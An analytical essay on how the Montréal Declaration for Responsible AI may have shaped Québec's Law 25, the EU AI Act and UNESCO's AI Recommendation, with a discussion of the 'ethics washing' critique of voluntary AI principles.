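Québec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, began a public consultation on AI in February 2020, four months before the government tabled Bill 64, which became Law 25. The regulator's *Document de consultation Intelligence artificielle* proposed 17 principles. The sixth, whose wording is very close to the French text published by Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, would let people demand an explanation of an automated decision. The Gouvernement du Québec guide to the new rules gives the wording adopted in the law.

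| Text | Date | French wording |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, clause 5.2 | December 2018 | "les facteurs et les paramètres les plus importants de la décision" |
| Regulator's paper, principle 6 | February 2020 | "des facteurs et des paramètres les plus importants ayant mené à" a decision |
| Law 25, as the guide gives it | Bill tabled in June 2020 | "les principaux facteurs et paramètres qui ont mené à la décision" |

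The regulator's paper contains the Declaration's phrase almost word for word, and a second match makes coincidence unlikely. Principle 16 of the paper would give supervisory authorities access to the code of algorithms "à des fins de vérification et de contrôle" (for verification and control), the same words as in clause 5.3 of the Declaration. The paper cites the GDPR and not the Declaration, but the regulator had signed the Declaration. The Commission d'accès à l'information's *Intelligence artificielle et protection des renseignements personnels* (2021), its follow-up to the consultation, notes that few other public bodies in Québec had done so. The regulator's staff very probably consulted the Declaration when they wrote the paper.

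The link between the paper and the law is less certain. Principle 6 also called for disclosing the logic of the automated mechanism, the GDPR's term, and a list of the personal information used. Law 25 includes the factors and parameters and the personal information, but not the logic. It therefore uses the Declaration's wording rather than the GDPR's, though both were available. Fasken's *Bill 64*, a law firm's guide to the bill, describes the bill's changes as inspired by the GDPR but discusses the factors and parameters among the points where the two differ.

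The government's drafters have not publicly explained their choice of wording. The regulator linked its consultation to the brief it later submitted on the bill, not to the drafting of the bill. The drafters could also have taken the words directly from the Declaration or from another source. On this evidence, the Declaration is strongly linked to the regulator's paper and probably linked to the wording of the law.

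If the phrase came from the Declaration, so did its vagueness. *Réponse au document de consultation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Torrès-Parent, 2020) is a reply to the regulator on behalf of Québec's commission on ethics in science and technology. It asked for a definition of "the most important parameters" and noted a proposal to specify what people should receive, such as the weight of each characteristic. Law 25 has no such definition, so it doesn't settle whether the borrower may learn that the debt lowered her score by 15 points.

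### What Québec would probably have done anyway

Several older laws could have led to much the same rule. In its brief on the bill, *Projet de loi no 64, Loi modernisant des dispositions législatives* (2020), the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, welcomed a reform inspired by newer laws elsewhere, such as the GDPR and California's privacy statute. The Commission was also pleased that the bill included several recommendations from its own 2016 report, which came out two years before the Declaration.

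The GDPR is the most likely reason Québec regulated automated decisions at all. It doesn't explain the phrase, but two other European texts might explain parts of it. Since 2017, a decree under France's 2016 law on digital government has required public bodies to disclose to a person, on request, the "paramètres" of an algorithm and, where appropriate, their weighting in that person's case. A 2019 EU regulation requires online platforms to publish the "principaux paramètres" that determine their rankings. A drafter in Québec could easily have read both in French.

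The Declaration and Law 25 both pair parameters with factors, but neither European text does. The French decree also goes further than Law 25 by covering the weighting, which would have told the borrower about her 15 points. A drafter who copied the decree would have had to leave that out. The European texts therefore weaken the case that the Declaration influenced the law's wording, but they do not overturn it.

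The duty to give reasons also has Canadian roots. Québec's administrative justice statute of 1996 already required public authorities to give reasons for unfavourable decisions, and in *Baker* (1999) the Supreme Court of Canada recognised that fairness sometimes requires written reasons. These rules explain why a ministry would owe reasons for an automated refusal, but not why a credit union would, so the GDPR is again the likelier source for private companies.

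The Declaration has no counterpart to the borrower's chance to put her case to an employee. In principle 8, the regulator proposed a right to have a person review a system's decision, and most respondents agreed. The GDPR was an obvious model, and in October 2018 the regulator had co-sponsored an international declaration by privacy commissioners that called for a right to challenge such decisions. Torrès-Parent's reply cited the Toronto Declaration when it supported the right of review. The Toronto Declaration and the privacy commissioners' declaration are therefore more likely soft-law sources for this part of Law 25 than the Montréal Declaration.

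Participants in the Declaration's workshops had little opportunity to press their demands again when the bill came up. The National Assembly's committee heard invited groups for about a week, from 22 to 29 September 2020, although the bill carried penalties. The Declaration, which nobody can enforce, had eight months of public workshops and other events. Berwald, Carpentier and Forcier (2020), in *Mémoire à la Commission des institutions de l'Assemblée nationale*, explained that Québec's human rights commission had declined its invitation because the notice was too short, and that the commission wanted a general consultation, open to everyone.

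Law 25 probably took the phrase "principal factors and parameters" from the Declaration, but not the right that the phrase describes. The wording still helps borrowers because it is easier to apply to a refusal letter than "the logic involved", whose meaning European courts took years to settle.

### Europe and the word "explicability"

The European route from declaration to law runs through the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleague Josh Cowls. Their paper *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019) condensed 47 principles from six documents into five principles. The six documents were the Montréal Declaration, the Asilomar principles and texts from an engineers' association, an EU ethics group, a House of Lords committee and an industry partnership.

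Four of the five principles came from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. The fifth, explicability, was added for AI. Floridi and Cowls used it to combine the questions of how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. It therefore covers much of the same content as the Declaration's principles 5 and 9.

That similarity is misleading, because Floridi and Cowls used the Montréal draft of November 2017, before it had any clauses on intelligibility or justification. The draft listed responsibility among its seven values, which supports half of their idea. But the other documents included explicit calls for transparency, accountability or intelligibility. Floridi and Cowls would almost certainly have arrived at the same five principles without the Montréal draft.

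The later steps have much better evidence.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| From the Montréal draft to explicability | One of six documents; no clause on explanation | Very weak |
| From explicability to the EU expert group's guidelines | Floridi sat on the group; its draft of December 2018 credited his project and used its five principles; the final text kept explicability | Strong |
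| From the guidelines to the AI Act's recitals | Recital 27 names the guidelines and repeats their seven requirements, including transparency | Strong |
| From the guidelines to the right to an explanation in Article 86 | Similar subject, but the European Commission's proposal of 2021 had no such right | Weak |

Recital 27 of the AI Act replaces the word "explicability" with "explainability", which it treats as one part of transparency. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, so this strong link does very little to help the applicant in Vienna.

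Article 86 would give her more. The European Parliament added it in 2023, after years of argument about whether the GDPR already contained a right to an explanation. If the expert group's guidelines had been the main reason for the right, it would probably have been in the Commission's first proposal, which was openly based on them. The unfinished argument over the GDPR better explains why Parliament added it. The Declaration itself therefore contributed little to the European rules, and later authors' citations of one another don't show that it contributed more.

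### What the UNESCO consultation carried

Dilhac was more directly involved in UNESCO's Recommendation. In 2020 UNESCO published a first draft by a group of experts and consulted on it through an online survey, meetings of national and regional stakeholders, and a deliberation with citizens. Algora Lab, Dilhac's research group at Université de Montréal, ran the deliberation with funding from Mila and the governments of Québec and Canada.

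*Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021) describes how the discussions of UNESCO's draft recommendations worked. Dilhac is one of its seven authors, so this is the organisers' own account. The method came from the Montréal workshops, and each discussion started from an invented scenario. Participants then judged whether the draft recommendations addressed the scenario's main ethical questions, suited the scenario and could be put into practice.

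| Format | Sessions | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative workshop | 37 | 287 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Larger online session, part webinar | 11 | 324 | About 2 hours |

The 611 participants came from 54 countries, a much wider range than in Montréal, but they did not represent the world's population. According to the organisers, 73% had a university degree, and 65% of those who answered a survey afterwards were between 18 and 34. Indigenous participants from several countries objected that UNESCO was including them as tokens. They thought the agenda and results were already fixed, and they resented being asked so late. Noiseau and colleagues partly accepted the criticism, because the experts had written the draft without consulting Indigenous peoples.

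The team sent UNESCO a report and believes that it contributed to the second draft. It highlights five points that it passed on:

- unequal power between countries
- the importance of local context
- overlapping forms of discrimination
- more recommendations on information and communication
- the emotional and relational effects of AI

The final Recommendation has a chapter on communication and information, and asks states for guidelines on how robots affect relationships between people. These passages match two of the five points. But communication is part of UNESCO's mandate, so a chapter on it was likely anyway, and the survey or the regional meetings could have raised the same concerns. Six months before UNESCO adopted the final text, Noiseau and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet know whether the citizens' views would stay in it.

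There is strong evidence that Montréal's people and methods reached UNESCO, but only weak evidence that they changed the Recommendation's text. For a refused loan applicant, the Recommendation's most valuable provision is a staff member who can correct the decision, and none of the five points concerns it. Participants may well have discussed this provision, since accountability was one of the workshop themes, but the organisers do not claim it as a result.

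### The case that declarations hold laws back

All three routes assume that a declaration can only help legislation or do nothing. Critics suspect that many declarations do harm. They speak of "ethics washing", by analogy with companies that advertise green values while they go on polluting. The claim has several premises, and they don't all have the same support:

1. Companies that expect binding rules would prefer voluntary principles.
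2. They therefore write, fund or help to negotiate such principles.
3. The principles are too vague and too weakly enforced to change what companies do.
4. Voters and legislators nevertheless take them as a sign that someone is dealing with the problem.
5. Laws therefore come later, or are weaker, than they would otherwise have been.

Dilhac's testimony supports the first two premises. In the record on openparliament.ca, he says that companies wanting to write the ethical principles and the laws themselves is a "very widespread" attitude. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, made a similar complaint in April 2019. He counted four ethicists among the group's 52 members and called the result ethics washing. He said that earlier drafts had listed uses of AI that Europe should never allow, called "red lines", and that pressure from industry reduced these to mere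 concerns.

The Declaration fits the second premise less well because most of its authors were academics. The university's own interest in AI's growth is a stronger reason for suspicion.

### Whether principles change what people do

*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), by Brent Mittelstadt, gave the best-known argument for the third premise. Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine, where a short list of principles does seem to work, and found that AI development lacked four things that medicine has. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, belong to a profession with a long history and established norms, use tested methods to turn principles into practice, and face legal and professional penalties when they fail.

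Dilhac's comparison with the Helsinki Declaration has a serious problem. Ethics committees can stop a medical study that doesn't follow the Helsinki principles, and journals can refuse to publish it, but nobody can stop a bank from using a credit score that doesn't follow the Montréal principles. A bank also doesn't share an applicant's aim the way a doctor shares a patient's, because the bank may profit from refusing her.

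The Québec regulator's consultation gives a small example of how a principle can fail to become law. Principle 3 would have banned using AI for "illegitimate" ends or with malicious intentions. Respondents objected that these terms were vague, that intention belongs mainly to criminal law, and that well-meant systems also do harm. The regulator withdrew the principle. By contrast, the phrase about factors and parameters, which described something a company could put in a letter, was kept.

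Studies of enforcement mostly support Mittelstadt. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019 and found that only about three in ten publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. Mentioning one doesn't mean it was used, since an internal committee would count even if it never met.

In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested whether a code of ethics changes decisions. They gave 11 scenarios to 63 students and 105 professional software developers, some of whom first saw the code of a large computing association. The code made no significant difference to their answers. The experiment used only a brief reading and imaginary cases, so it doesn't rule out that years of training would work better.

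Specific commitments made publicly may do somewhat better. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary AI safety promises to the White House. On average, the companies earned just over half of the available points, but only 17% for protecting their models from theft. The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more in private. They also don't show what the companies would have done without the promises. The researchers could score the companies because the promises specified particular actions, which few clauses of the Declaration do.

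### Whether anyone waited

Experimental evidence from another field supports the fourth premise. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found in 2019 that when companies took modest voluntary steps on the environment, the American public, activists and officials became less supportive of government regulation. A university's declaration might reduce support less than a company's own programme would, because it doesn't show that any company has changed.

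Public consultations could have a similar effect. Noiseau and colleagues, who organised one, discuss critics who see deliberation as a way to legitimise a technology. Their example is a consultation on nanotechnology in which one participant insisted that the field served only private interests. The organisers eventually excluded him and attributed the episode to poor recruitment. If organisers exclude people who reject a technology, the reported agreement will look broader than it is.

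The fifth premise is the weakest in Québec. The government tabled Bill 64 a year and a half after the Declaration's launch, which is quick for a reform of two whole statutes. Federal legislation has taken far longer, but the bills failed because of an election and the end of a parliamentary session. There is no sign that anyone in Ottawa was waiting to see whether the Declaration would work. In Europe, the Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the expert group's guidelines. The proposal banned social scoring by public authorities, one of the red lines Metzinger had wanted. The voluntary guidelines were weaker than the law that followed, but they didn't prevent it.

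Britain is a better example for the critics because it has put an international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law. Even without the agreement, though, the government might have found another reason to postpone the law.

### Principles first, then legislation

Dilhac told the parliamentary committee that ethical principles should come first, followed by standards, regulations and legislation. He also thought there was little time to act, because once the digital infrastructure was finished, there would be "little or no leeway". On this view, a declaration is preparation for a law, and legislatures still need to pass one.

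A year after the launch, Luccioni and Bengio (2019) took a related position in *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that laws on technology usually come too late, so researchers should consider the consequences of their work without waiting for legislation. They acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to turn principles into practice. They also wanted laws, and cited the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines as evidence that a norm can affect even those it doesn't bind. The United States never signed the treaty, but American companies stopped making the mines.

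The mines treaty is better evidence about treaties than about declarations. It bound well over a hundred countries, so manufacturers lost customers as well as respectability. A bank that ignores the Declaration loses customers only if they find out and care.

The Declaration could have reassured people whether or not Dilhac and Bengio meant it to, so their intentions don't settle what effect it had. Dilhac's order of events is also unusual. The EU adopted the GDPR, with its right to contest automated decisions, in 2016, before nearly all of the AI declarations existed. Québec's legislators then drew on the GDPR and probably on the Declaration too. If they had turned only the Declaration's principles into law, the borrower might have received reasons for the decision but would have had no employee to send her observations to.
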